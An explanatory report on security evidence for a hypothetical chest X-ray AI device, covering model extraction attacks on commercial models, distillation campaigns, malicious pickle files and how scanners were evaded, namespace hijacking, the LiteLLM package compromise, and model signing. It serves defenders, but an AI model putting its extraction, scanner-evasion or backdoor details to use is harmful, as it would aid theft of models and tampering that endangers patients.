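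This argument reasonably supports using DP-SGD with a large *ε*, but it doesn't justify presenting the result as a proof of privacy. At *ε* = 8, confidence that attackers will fail has to come from attack tests and audits, as it would for a defence with no guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues recommend combining the theoretical analysis with audits. A developer should also report *ε*, *δ* and whether the guarantee applies per image or per patient, since "trained with differential privacy" means little without these details.

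### When leakage affects safety

Most leakage harms only privacy, since the device still flags collapsed lungs just as well. But the memorisation behind a leak can cause wrong diagnoses even without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's old records shifts a model's predictions on that patient's future records, including some records made after the patient's health changed. This suggests that models sometimes rely on features of the patient instead of signs of the disease. If the X-ray device trained on several images of a patient's healthy lungs, it might be less likely to flag a collapse in the same patient a year later.

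This matters for the X-ray device because the hospitals that supply its training data also use it, so many of its patients will be in the training set. An accuracy test that uses only new patients would miss the problem. The developer can reuse the shadow models from its membership tests to compare how often a patient's new collapsed lung is flagged by models trained on that patient's earlier images and by models that were not. If the models trained on the earlier images miss more collapsed lungs, the developer should treat memorisation as a safety hazard and give it its own acceptance criterion.

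## How is resistance to model extraction shown?

An attacker who learns nothing about patients from the X-ray device's answers may still use those answers to copy the model. Testers measure resistance to this by trying to build a copy and reporting how closely it matches the device after a given number of queries. That measurement doesn't cover theft of the model file, so the developer also needs evidence of how well the file is protected.

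### Recovering, imitating and stealing a model

An attacker can try to recover a model's parameters by working backwards from its answers, or imitate its behaviour by training a new model on many of its answers. The new model's parameters may be very different from the original's. An attacker can also steal the model file without querying the model, by breaking into a server, bribing an employee or taking a device apart.

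*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals for a copy of a model. An accurate copy does the task as well as the original, while a high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original on all inputs. A competitor who wants to sell a similar product needs only accuracy, but someone looking for X-rays that the device will misread needs fidelity, because the copy has to make the same mistakes.

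According to the NIST taxonomy, recovering a model exactly from its answers alone is impossible, and building a copy that always behaves identically is computationally infeasible in general. This gives a developer little assurance, because the result concerns the hardest cases and some models are very easy to copy.

### Copying a model with three queries

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, start with logistic regression, a simple model that returns a probability. With two input features *x*₁ and *x*₂, the probability is

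*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

The attacker wants the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the intercept *b*. Converting *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), gives *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, so each query provides one linear equation in the three unknowns, and three well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
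| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.99 | *w*₁ is about 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | −0.99 | *w*₂ is about −1 |

The attacker can now compute the model's output for any input without querying it. The only uncertainty comes from rounding. A reported 0.73 could be anything from 0.725 to 0.735, which puts *w*₁ between 0.97 and 1.02.

Copying a logistic model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for the logistic models they tested. They also trained a ten-class model on Amazon's prediction service and copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tried.

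A model is harder to copy if it returns only its decision, as the X-ray device does. When the two-class linear models returned only decisions, the team needed 827 queries on average to build a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. That is about 20 times as many as when the models returned probabilities. Small neural networks took about 108,000 queries.

The X-ray device's network is far larger, and no attacker could recover all of it within the example budget of 30,000 queries. Each answer is either flag or no flag, so it gives the attacker at most one bit of information, and the whole budget gives at most 30,000 bits. A network with 7 million parameters of 16 bits each contains 112 million bits.

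But the attacker may know most of the network. Suppose the developer had left the public pretrained model unchanged and trained only a final layer on its 1,024 outputs. The attacker could download the public part and would have only 1,025 parameters to find. These amount to about 16,000 bits, so the counting argument no longer helps. If the factor of 20 applied too, about 20,000 queries would produce a close copy. That is a rough extrapolation, but it gives the developer a reason to retrain every layer. The counting argument also doesn't rule out imitation, which can succeed without recovering the parameters.

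### One layer of a commercial language model

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two large commercial language models, OpenAI's ada and babbage, with under $20 of queries.

A language model's last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. It calculates them from a much shorter list of *h* internal numbers, so the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. The researchers collected lists until each new one was a combination of earlier ones, and so found that *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. From the same lists they calculated the layer's parameters, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation. OpenAI's interface showed only the five highest scores, but it also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could see the other scores by raising a few tokens at a time into the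 top five.

OpenAI and Google afterwards changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers, and no immediate practical harm from exposing this one. They also found that the attack cost a tenth as much when customers could both adjust scores and see probabilities. Each option looks harmless alone, so a developer should test every combination the interface allows, including any that only service engineers use.

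### Copying on an industrial scale

Imitation is now a large business problem for companies that sell access to chatbots. The imitator trains a model on the chatbot's answers, a technique called distillation that is legitimate if the chatbot's owner agrees. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. A joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), later accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns.

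Outsiders cannot easily check who was responsible for a distillation campaign. None of the three companies that Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed people linked to Moonshot for part of another campaign without offering hard evidence. Knowing the methods is still more useful to other developers than knowing who used them.

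### What an attacker can do with a copy

Google Threat Intelligence Group says that extraction does not typically put ordinary users at risk, because it mainly harms the companies whose models are copied. This is reasonable for chatbots, but someone with a copy of the X-ray device's model can prepare manipulated images offline, where query limits and monitoring cannot stop them.

A copy can also help an attacker recover training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model first, then reconstructed the faces of 40 people with about a twentieth of the queries needed to attack the model directly.

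How much an extracted copy helps an attacker depends on what they could do without it. Finlayson and colleagues fooled their target model using a substitute built without querying the target. If the X-ray device is equally vulnerable to substitutes, preventing extraction would achieve little.

### Query limits and coarser outputs

A limit on queries is easy to verify, since testers can try to exceed it. Whether it stops copying depends on how many accounts the attacker has. The campaigns against Anthropic averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a cap of 1,000 per account would not have affected the average account. Hospital accounts are harder to get than chatbot accounts, but an intruder who controlled 20 of them could make 30,000 queries in a day and a half under the X-ray device's limit of 1,000 a day per account.

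The limit could delay treatment if the device refused a real X-ray on a busy night. A hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year sends about 137 a day, which is well below the limit. Still, if the scanner's own account reached the limit, it would be safer for the device to send an alert than to refuse the X-ray.

A thief can also copy the device without querying it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that chatbot companies struggle to stop copiers from buying other people's conversations. The hospital's archive poses a similar risk for the X-ray device. If it stores each X-ray with the device's answer, a thief who obtains the archive gets 50,000 examples for every year of use, more than the whole query budget.

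Returning less information per answer also makes a model harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only the model's decisions. The X-ray device already returns only a flag, so its developer should be wary of adding a confidence score or a map of suspicious areas later.

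Companies that sell language models now hide most of the model's reasoning to make extraction harder. The journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a test of fixing software bugs, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). If attempts succeed independently at the lower rate, 1,000 of them still have an 86% chance of at least one success.

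These restrictions also hinder honest users. O'Shei objects that the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. On several models, Anthropic has stopped new customers from editing the conversation around recorded reasoning, though it acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. Similarly, a radiologist might want to see the confidence score, which would also help an attacker.

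### Watching for copying

Monitoring means looking for patterns across queries that each seem innocent. Anthropic noticed accounts with synchronised timing and shared payment methods, and variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. On a hospital network, the signs might be X-rays that match no patient, or hundreds of nearly identical images.

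Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods, which include hiding reasoning and detecting attempts to extract it, have cut the data that copiers collect by about 90 to 99%. However, a company can count only the copying it notices, so the real reduction may be smaller. Copiers also adapt, and one network of resellers hid its copying among requests from unrelated customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often defeat systems that look for suspicious queries.

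The developer of the X-ray device can get better evidence by running its own extraction attacks on a test installation, mixed with a recording of normal hospital traffic. The testers should know the detection rules and try to avoid triggering them. The useful results are the number of queries the testers make before the alarm goes off and the number of false alarms.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest subtly altering a chatbot's answers to suspected copiers, and Google uses defences that can make the copies worse. Altering answers would be dangerous in a medical device. If the X-ray device wrongly flagged a user as a copier, it would give a false answer about a real patient.

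### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark helps an owner recognise a copy. For example, the developer could make 20 artificial images, toss a coin for each to decide whether the device should flag it, and include them in the training data. An unrelated model would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of giving the chosen answer on at least 18 of them, so a competitor's product that does so suggests copying. A fingerprint leaves the model unchanged. The owner searches for inputs on which the model answers differently from independently trained ones, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same unusual answers.

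Either could help in a lawsuit, but neither stops an attacker who keeps the copy on a private computer, where the owner cannot test it. A copy trained on the device's answers might not carry the watermark, because the copier probably never queried the device with the secret images. This kind of watermark is also a backdoor in the developer's own product, and the developer would have to show that no real X-ray triggers it. The watermark should therefore not count as a safety measure.

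### Plotting fidelity against queries

A 98% agreement rate between a copied model and the original means little without the number of queries used to build the copy and the inputs used to compare the two. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement both on realistic test data and on inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts. The table shows their results for a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters that returned probabilities.

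| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

When an attacker has made few queries, the copy agrees with the original model more often on test data than on random inputs. One likely reason is that most realistic inputs are easy, far from the boundary between two answers. An attacker who wants to push an X-ray across that boundary needs the copy to be accurate near it, so testers should also report agreement on borderline X-rays.

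For the X-ray device, the example requirement allows 30,000 queries to raise agreement by at most 2 percentage points over a model trained only on public X-rays. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Queries | Agreement with the device | Gain over public X-rays alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | – |
| 10,000 | 91.6% | 0.6 points |
| 30,000 | 92.0% | 1.0 points |
| 100,000 | 93.6% | 2.6 points |

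Suppose the testers compared the two models on 2,000 X-rays, and only one of the two agreed with the device on 6% of them. The true gain at 30,000 queries is then below about 1.9 points with 95% confidence, so the device passes. A measured gain of 1.8 points would not have been a convincing pass, because the true gain could have been as high as 2.7. The pass depends heavily on the query budget, as the last row shows. With four accounts instead of one, the attacker could make 120,000 queries between monthly reviews, enough to exceed the limit.

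A small gain may also mean that the testers were bad at copying. They should start from the same public pretrained model as the developer and choose each batch of queries based on earlier answers. As a check, they can repeat the attack with the device's internal scores and no query limit. If the copy is still poor, the attack is probably at fault. They should also use each copy to prepare manipulated images and count the flags these suppress, because agreement measures that harm only indirectly.

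### Should secrecy count as a safety control?

Many security engineers would object to giving secrecy any credit. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. A model's parameters make a poor key because every hospital has the same ones and each answer reveals a little about them. Retraining changes the parameters, but the new model may behave so much like the old one that a copy of the old one is still useful to an attacker.

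The usual argument for secrecy is that it delays attackers. At 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with one account needs 100 days to make 100,000 queries, and someone may notice in the meantime. Secrecy also deters attackers with little skill or patience, who are probably the majority.

Resistance to extraction deserves only a little credit as a defence, because the NIST taxonomy cautions that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detection. The developer should therefore run its white-box tests as if the model were public. If the device fails them, secrecy might justify keeping it in use for a few months while the developer prepares a fix. The developer would then have to make a specific claim, such as that an attacker with one account needs at least 100 days to extract the model, and show that the hospital would detect the attempt sooner.

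### When the attacker has the device

All this assumes that the attacker can reach the model only through its interface. If the developer built the model into a portable scanner, an attacker could buy one second-hand and read the model file from its storage, bypassing any query limit. Encrypting the file helps only if the key is stored where the attacker cannot read it, such as in a tamper-resistant chip.

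Even a protected chip can leak information about the model it runs. The NIST taxonomy describes researchers who recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals a processor gives off. Others extracted parts of larger image-recognition networks with Rowhammer, which accesses memory so rapidly that it disturbs neighbouring cells.

Software tests cannot show resistance to such attacks, so the developer needs a hardware-security laboratory to attack the finished product and report the equipment, skill and time it used. Giving each scanner its own key limits the damage from a leaked key, but not from an extracted model, because every scanner contains the same model.

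## How are third-party models, data and software checked?

Much of the X-ray device comes from other companies, so someone who wants to harm patients through it could attack one of those companies instead of the developer or the hospital. The developer first has to list the parts that come from outside, then collect evidence of where each one came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.

### What the X-ray device inherits

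| Inherited part | What could go wrong | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | The file runs malicious code, or the parameters contain a backdoor | Source, exact version and scan results |
| Public or purchased images | Someone replaces images after the publisher lists them | Source, date and hash of each file |
| Labels from contractors | A contractor mislabels chosen images | Who labelled what; answers on hidden test images |
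| Software libraries, including those that other libraries need | An attacker publishes a malicious release | Exact versions and build records |
| Conversion and build tools | The tool alters the model or leaks passwords | Comparison of the model's outputs before and after |
| Processors and their software | The hardware gives wrong results or hidden access | Tests on the final hardware |
| Updates to any of these | A safe part becomes a malicious one | A new check for each version |

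The list can also expose mistakes in the threat model. The example poisoning requirement assumes an attacker who controls 3% of the images but none of the labels. If one contractor labels 40% of the images, that assumption is wrong for an attacker who can bribe its staff. The developer could check the contractor's work by mixing in images with known labels, and a contractor who labels 300 of them without a mistake probably has an error rate below 1%. But a dishonest contractor who mislabels only images of patients with pacemakers might still pass.

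### Model files that run code

Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can import and run almost any Python function, so a malicious pickle file can steal passwords as soon as someone loads the model.

In February 2025 the software security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Each gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. ReversingLabs found them because its scanner looks for files that can run code, start new processes or open network connections.

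Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. One likely reason is that the files used an unusual compression format, which also prevented the standard loading function from opening them. The files were also damaged just after the malicious instructions. The scanner first checked whether the whole file was valid, and stopped with an error. Python runs the instructions one by one, so it had already run the malicious ones before it reached the damage. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a trial than a real campaign. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed its scanner.

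The simplest protection against malicious code in a model file is a file format that cannot contain code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the model's parameter values, although these can still contain a backdoor.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) had found it in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but included older repositories, so the two figures do not show how fast its use is falling. Many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats, and the developer should make sure its software loads the safetensors version.

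If only a pickle file exists, a restricted loader can refuse to run any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has done this by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they examined contained a model that this loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models still load, often without the user noticing. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that derives a separate approved list for each library from its source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. The developer of the X-ray device needs to load the pretrained model only once, so it could do this on an isolated computer and save the parameters as safetensors.

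### What file scanners miss

Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The last two columns of the table include only files that the scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
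| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan's perfect score in the last column is misleading, because it could not read seven of the malicious files. Their creators had put the harmful instructions where a machine-learning library would find them but the older scanners would not. A developer should therefore treat an unreadable file as a failed check.

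Older scanners mostly look for the names of dangerous functions. Qin and colleagues built two files that evade this check by changing a lookup table inside Python and then calling the dangerous function by its number in the table. ModelScan read both files and marked them as safe. Looking for names also causes false alarms, because harmless models often use the same functions. If 1 in 10,000 downloaded files were malicious, PickleScan would flag about 2,870 harmless files for every malicious one, and DITTO about 70. Staff who face thousands of false alarms are likely to start ignoring them.

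DITTO traces what a file would do without running the dangerous steps, then asks a language model whether those steps are normal for rebuilding a model. The results depend on the language model, and with one smaller model DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Even with no misses in 92 files, the true miss rate for similar attacks could be about 3%. As with backdoor scanners, the figures probably overstate how well these tools would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

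### Abandoned and imitated names

Programs usually fetch a model by the publisher's name and the model's name. On Hugging Face, if a publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the same publisher name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) illustrates the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. After DentalAI deletes its account, an attacker registers the company's name and uploads a malicious model with the same name as the original. Every program that still fetches the model by those names then receives the attacker's version.

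The switch is even harder to notice if another company has bought DentalAI and taken over its models. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and those programs load the malicious model instead.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They searched each service's catalogue for models whose publishers had disappeared, and registered one abandoned name from each. They then uploaded models under those names and gained access to the machines that ran the models. At Google, they could reach only an isolated part of the system. Google now scans for abandoned models every day, but thousands of open-source projects also referred to names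 that anyone could claim. The researchers did not report any criminal use of the method.

Criminals have used a simpler method, imitation. In spring 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, into a repository with a similar name. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo* (2026), the instructions included running a script that downloaded password-stealing malware. The security firm HiddenLayer reported the repository, and Hugging Face disabled access to it. The repository had reached 244,000 downloads, according to Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*. Automated requests can inflate such counts, so the number of victims may be much smaller. A safe model format would not have helped, because the malicious code was in a separate script.

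A developer can prevent a model from being swapped later by requesting one exact version instead of the latest one under that name. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. Neither step helps if the first download was malicious, so the developer should follow a link from the publisher's website rather than search for the model by name.

Few open-source projects seem to check where their models come from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found that open-source projects still referred to 22.1% of them. They found no checks of a model's origin in the common patterns of code that used these models. Their method finds only common patterns, so it could miss a few careful projects, and a flag does not prove that a model is malicious.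 Medical device makers may be stricter than the average open-source project.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets software use language models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The malware collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and sent them to a website the attackers controlled. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process. A developer's list of suppliers should therefore include its security tools.

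FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a mistake by the attackers helped to expose them. Their malware kept launching copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM, but a code editor plugin needed it. FutureSearch then noticed that the new version had no matching release in LiteLLM's public source code.

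LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the registry. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. It estimates from the package's normal traffic that 40–50% of installations automatically took the latest version. LiteLLM's official ready-made installation was unaffected because it used fixed versions.

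PyPI recommends two precautions that would have protected the X-ray device's developer:

- **A lock file** lists the exact version and hash of every package, so that a new release cannot install itself. A plain list of version numbers is not enough.
- **A cooldown** refuses any release that is less than, say, three days old. This gives other people time to discover malware, though it must allow exceptions for urgent security fixes.

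A cooldown works only if somebody notices the malware before the cooldown ends. This attack might have gone unnoticed for longer without the bug that crashed the engineer's computer.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a record of the source code and process that produced a piece of software. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how trustworthy these records are. At its first build level, the producer supplies a record. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At the third, the service also has protections that make the record hard to forge.

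The malicious LiteLLM releases bypassed the company's normal build process, so a system that required a valid provenance record of how each package was built would have rejected them. But LiteLLM adopted PyPI's scheme for these records only after the attack, so a missing record would not have looked suspicious at the time. Provenance also would not stop an attacker who put malware into the source code, because the build service would produce a genuine record for the infected package.

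The record for a trained model would have to cover the training data, the code and the settings. Few suppliers can provide such a record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that most mainstream training platforms put ease of use ahead of verifiability. The publisher of the X-ray device's pretrained model may be able to prove that it uploaded the file, but it probably can't prove which images it used for training.

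### Web data that changes after it was listed

Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. The people who compiled the list may have checked every image, but website owners can change the images later. If a website's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and replace the original images with poisoned ones. Two developers who use the same dataset in different years may therefore train on different images.

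ETSI recommends that developers record at least the address of each scraped page and the date and time of the download. If someone later reports that a site served poisoned images in May, a developer can check whether it downloaded anything from that site in May. This record does not show whether an image had changed since the dataset's compilers checked it. To exclude changed images, the compilers have to publish a hash of each image, and the developer has to discard any image that does not match its hash. This also excludes some harmless images, such as those a website has resized.

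### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. US law already requires makers of cyber devices to give one to the FDA. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), three standards dominate: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation; CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP; and SWID Tags, which NIST maintains for identifying software. SPDX and CycloneDX began with ordinary software and now have fields for AI:

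- **SPDX 3.0** has separate sets of fields for models and datasets. They cover matters such as training settings, known limitations and how someone collected the data.
- **CycloneDX** lists a model as a component, with its licence, documentation and links to other sources.

Governments are encouraging the use of AI bills of materials. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for them. These are voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that they could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.

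A complete and accurate bill of materials can still include malicious components. On the morning of the LiteLLM attack, it would have listed "litellm 1.82.8", the correct name and version of a malicious package. Once someone discovers the problem, the developer can use the list to find out within minutes which products contain that version. The list must include indirect dependencies, because LiteLLM reached FutureSearch through one.

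Many entries also come from the supplier's own description. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated these lists with a tool that takes its information from a model's public page. The fake OpenAI repository had copied the original's description almost word for word, so such a tool would probably have produced nearly the same list for both. An assessor should ask which entries someone has verified, and how.

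### Re-running the supplier's evaluations

Repeating a supplier's accuracy test can show whether the developer received the model that the supplier described, but it does not reveal a backdoor. If the supplier reports 90% accuracy on a public test set and the developer measures 85% on the same images, chance cannot explain the gap, because the same model should give almost identical answers to the same images. Either the file is different, the developer prepared the images differently, or the published figure is wrong.

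Comparing individual answers is a more sensitive check than comparing accuracy, because two models can both score 90% and make different mistakes. The developer should ask the supplier for its model's answers on a few hundred images and compare them with the answers from the copy it received. A model with a well-made backdoor would still pass both checks.

### What can a small manufacturer demand?

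The developer of the X-ray device has little influence over a large AI company. Suppose the later version that reads referral letters uses a language model on that company's servers. The developer then has no file to scan, and the provider could replace the model overnight. It makes sense to ask first for things that cost the provider little:

- a fixed version of the model, with several months' notice before it changes or disappears
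- prompt notice of any security incident that affects the model
- security test results, including the attacks the testers tried and the failures they found

ETSI's standard supports only some of these requests. It requires model developers to publish hashes of the components they release ("shall"), but only recommends that they share their documentation, name their sources of training data and let customers try new versions early ("should"). A provider could therefore follow the standard and still refuse to say where its data came from. A small manufacturer is even less likely to obtain the data itself or a right to inspect the provider's systems. A group of manufacturers, or a large hospital chain that makes disclosure a condition of purchase, might obtain more.

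ETSI also requires due diligence on outside suppliers. This usually means a questionnaire, whose answers are mostly the supplier's own claims. Even honest answers don't cover later security failures, such as stolen passwords. Due diligence is still useful for ruling out suppliers that have no process for handling vulnerabilities or cannot say who is allowed to publish a release.

If a supplier discloses little, the developer can look for a better-documented model, even if it is slightly less accurate. If there is no alternative, ETSI requires the system operator to write a justification for using a poorly documented model. For the X-ray device, the operator is the hospital, although the developer chose the model. The developer must still assess the risk and put controls in place, so it would be sensible for the developer to draft the justification too.

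These controls should be designed for a model that may be malicious. The developer can block the device's internet access so that hidden code cannot send out patients' images. It can also enforce the most important safety rules in software outside the model, or run a second model trained without using the suspect one. An image manipulated to fool one model often fools another, but a backdoor's trigger should normally work only on models that inherited the backdoor. If the device raised a flag whenever either model did, the supplier's backdoor alone could not suppress the flag. However, there would be more false flags. If each model wrongly flagged 7.8% of X-rays without a collapsed lung, the two together could wrongly flag up to 15.6%.

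## What do model integrity checks prove?

Test results for the X-ray device apply only to the version the testers examined. An integrity check tests whether a model file or a running model is still that version. Someone could alter the model on the developer's server, on the hospital's disk or in the memory of the computer that runs it, so the developer needs a check in each place.

### Hashes

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer records the hash of the approved model, and the hospital compares it with the hash of the file it received. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit codes, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same code.

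Some older checksums offer no protection against attackers. The FDA warns manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) for security. A CRC catches random transmission errors, but its arithmetic is so simple that an attacker can alter a model and then adjust a few more bytes so that the CRC value matches the original.

A hash is also only as trustworthy as its source. If the developer publishes the model and its hash on the same server, an intruder can replace both.

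### Signing the whole component

A digital signature removes this weakness, because an intruder who replaces the model cannot sign the replacement without the developer's private key. The device verifies the signature with the matching public key, which the developer builds in at the factory.

The signature has to cover more than the weights (the model's learned parameters), because an attacker could suppress flags by changing other files:

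| Part of the X-ray device | What an attacker could do by altering it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Add a backdoor or destroy the model's accuracy |
| Configuration | Make the software assemble the network wrongly |
| Preprocessing code | Crop the edges of each image, where a small collapse may show |
| Decision threshold | Raise the score needed for a flag from 0.5 to 0.95 |

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the bundle with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. According to the documentation for the software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program first checks the signature on the list, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it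 with the listed one. If someone changes the threshold file, its hash no longer matches the listed one, and if they also update the list to match, the signature check fails.

Integrity checks cover only the items the developer lists. If the model's decision threshold is stored in a hospital database instead of a listed file, someone can change it and every check will still pass. The device must also accept only signatures from a trusted signer, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key and produce a valid signature.

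Some large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs its Granite language models but still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. OpenSSF worked with the model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when authors upload them, though an intruder who took over an author's account could presumably get a valid signature too. These examples don't show how many users verify the signatures. The developer of the X-ray device doesn't have to wait for its suppliers, since it can sign its own releases and make the device refuse anything else.

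### From the disk to the processor

An integrity check at delivery can't detect later changes to the file. The FDA recommends validating software, firmware and configuration before execution. The safest way is to read each file into memory once, check that copy and use the same copy. If the software checks the file on disk and then reads it again, an attacker can replace the file between the two reads.

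Checking at every start is quick for small models but slow for the largest. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that hashing a model of nearly a terabyte on an ordinary processor can take tens of minutes, and proposes using the graphics processor (GPU) instead. At 30 minutes per terabyte, hashing a model the size of the X-ray device's, with 7 million 16-bit parameters, would take about 0.03 seconds.

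An intruder who controls the computer could delete the check. Secure boot makes this harder by using code or a key fixed in the hardware to verify the first program that runs. That program verifies the operating system, which verifies the device's software, which verifies the model. Many secure-boot systems stop at the operating system, so the developer has to add the checks on the software and the model. Even a complete chain covers only start-up, so an intruder who exploits a bug later can still change the software while it runs.

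Remote attestation lets the developer's server check the device from a distance. As each program loads, the device records its hash in a security chip. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an earlier answer. The server then compares the hashes with those of the approved release. This is much better evidence than the device's own report of its version number, which compromised software could fake, but it shows what the computer loaded rather than what is in memory now.

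Attestation also does not link a particular flag to a particular model. Sharif writes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. Such a signature could help an investigation after a missed diagnosis, but it would not show that the output was correct.

### Changing a model in memory

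Rowhammer, a technique of rapid memory access that can help an attacker extract a model, can also alter the model after it has passed every check at loading. Changing one bit can be enough to damage the model. A 16-bit weight has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the number's scale) and ten for the digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655, while flipping the lowest digit bit changes the weight by at most 0.1%.

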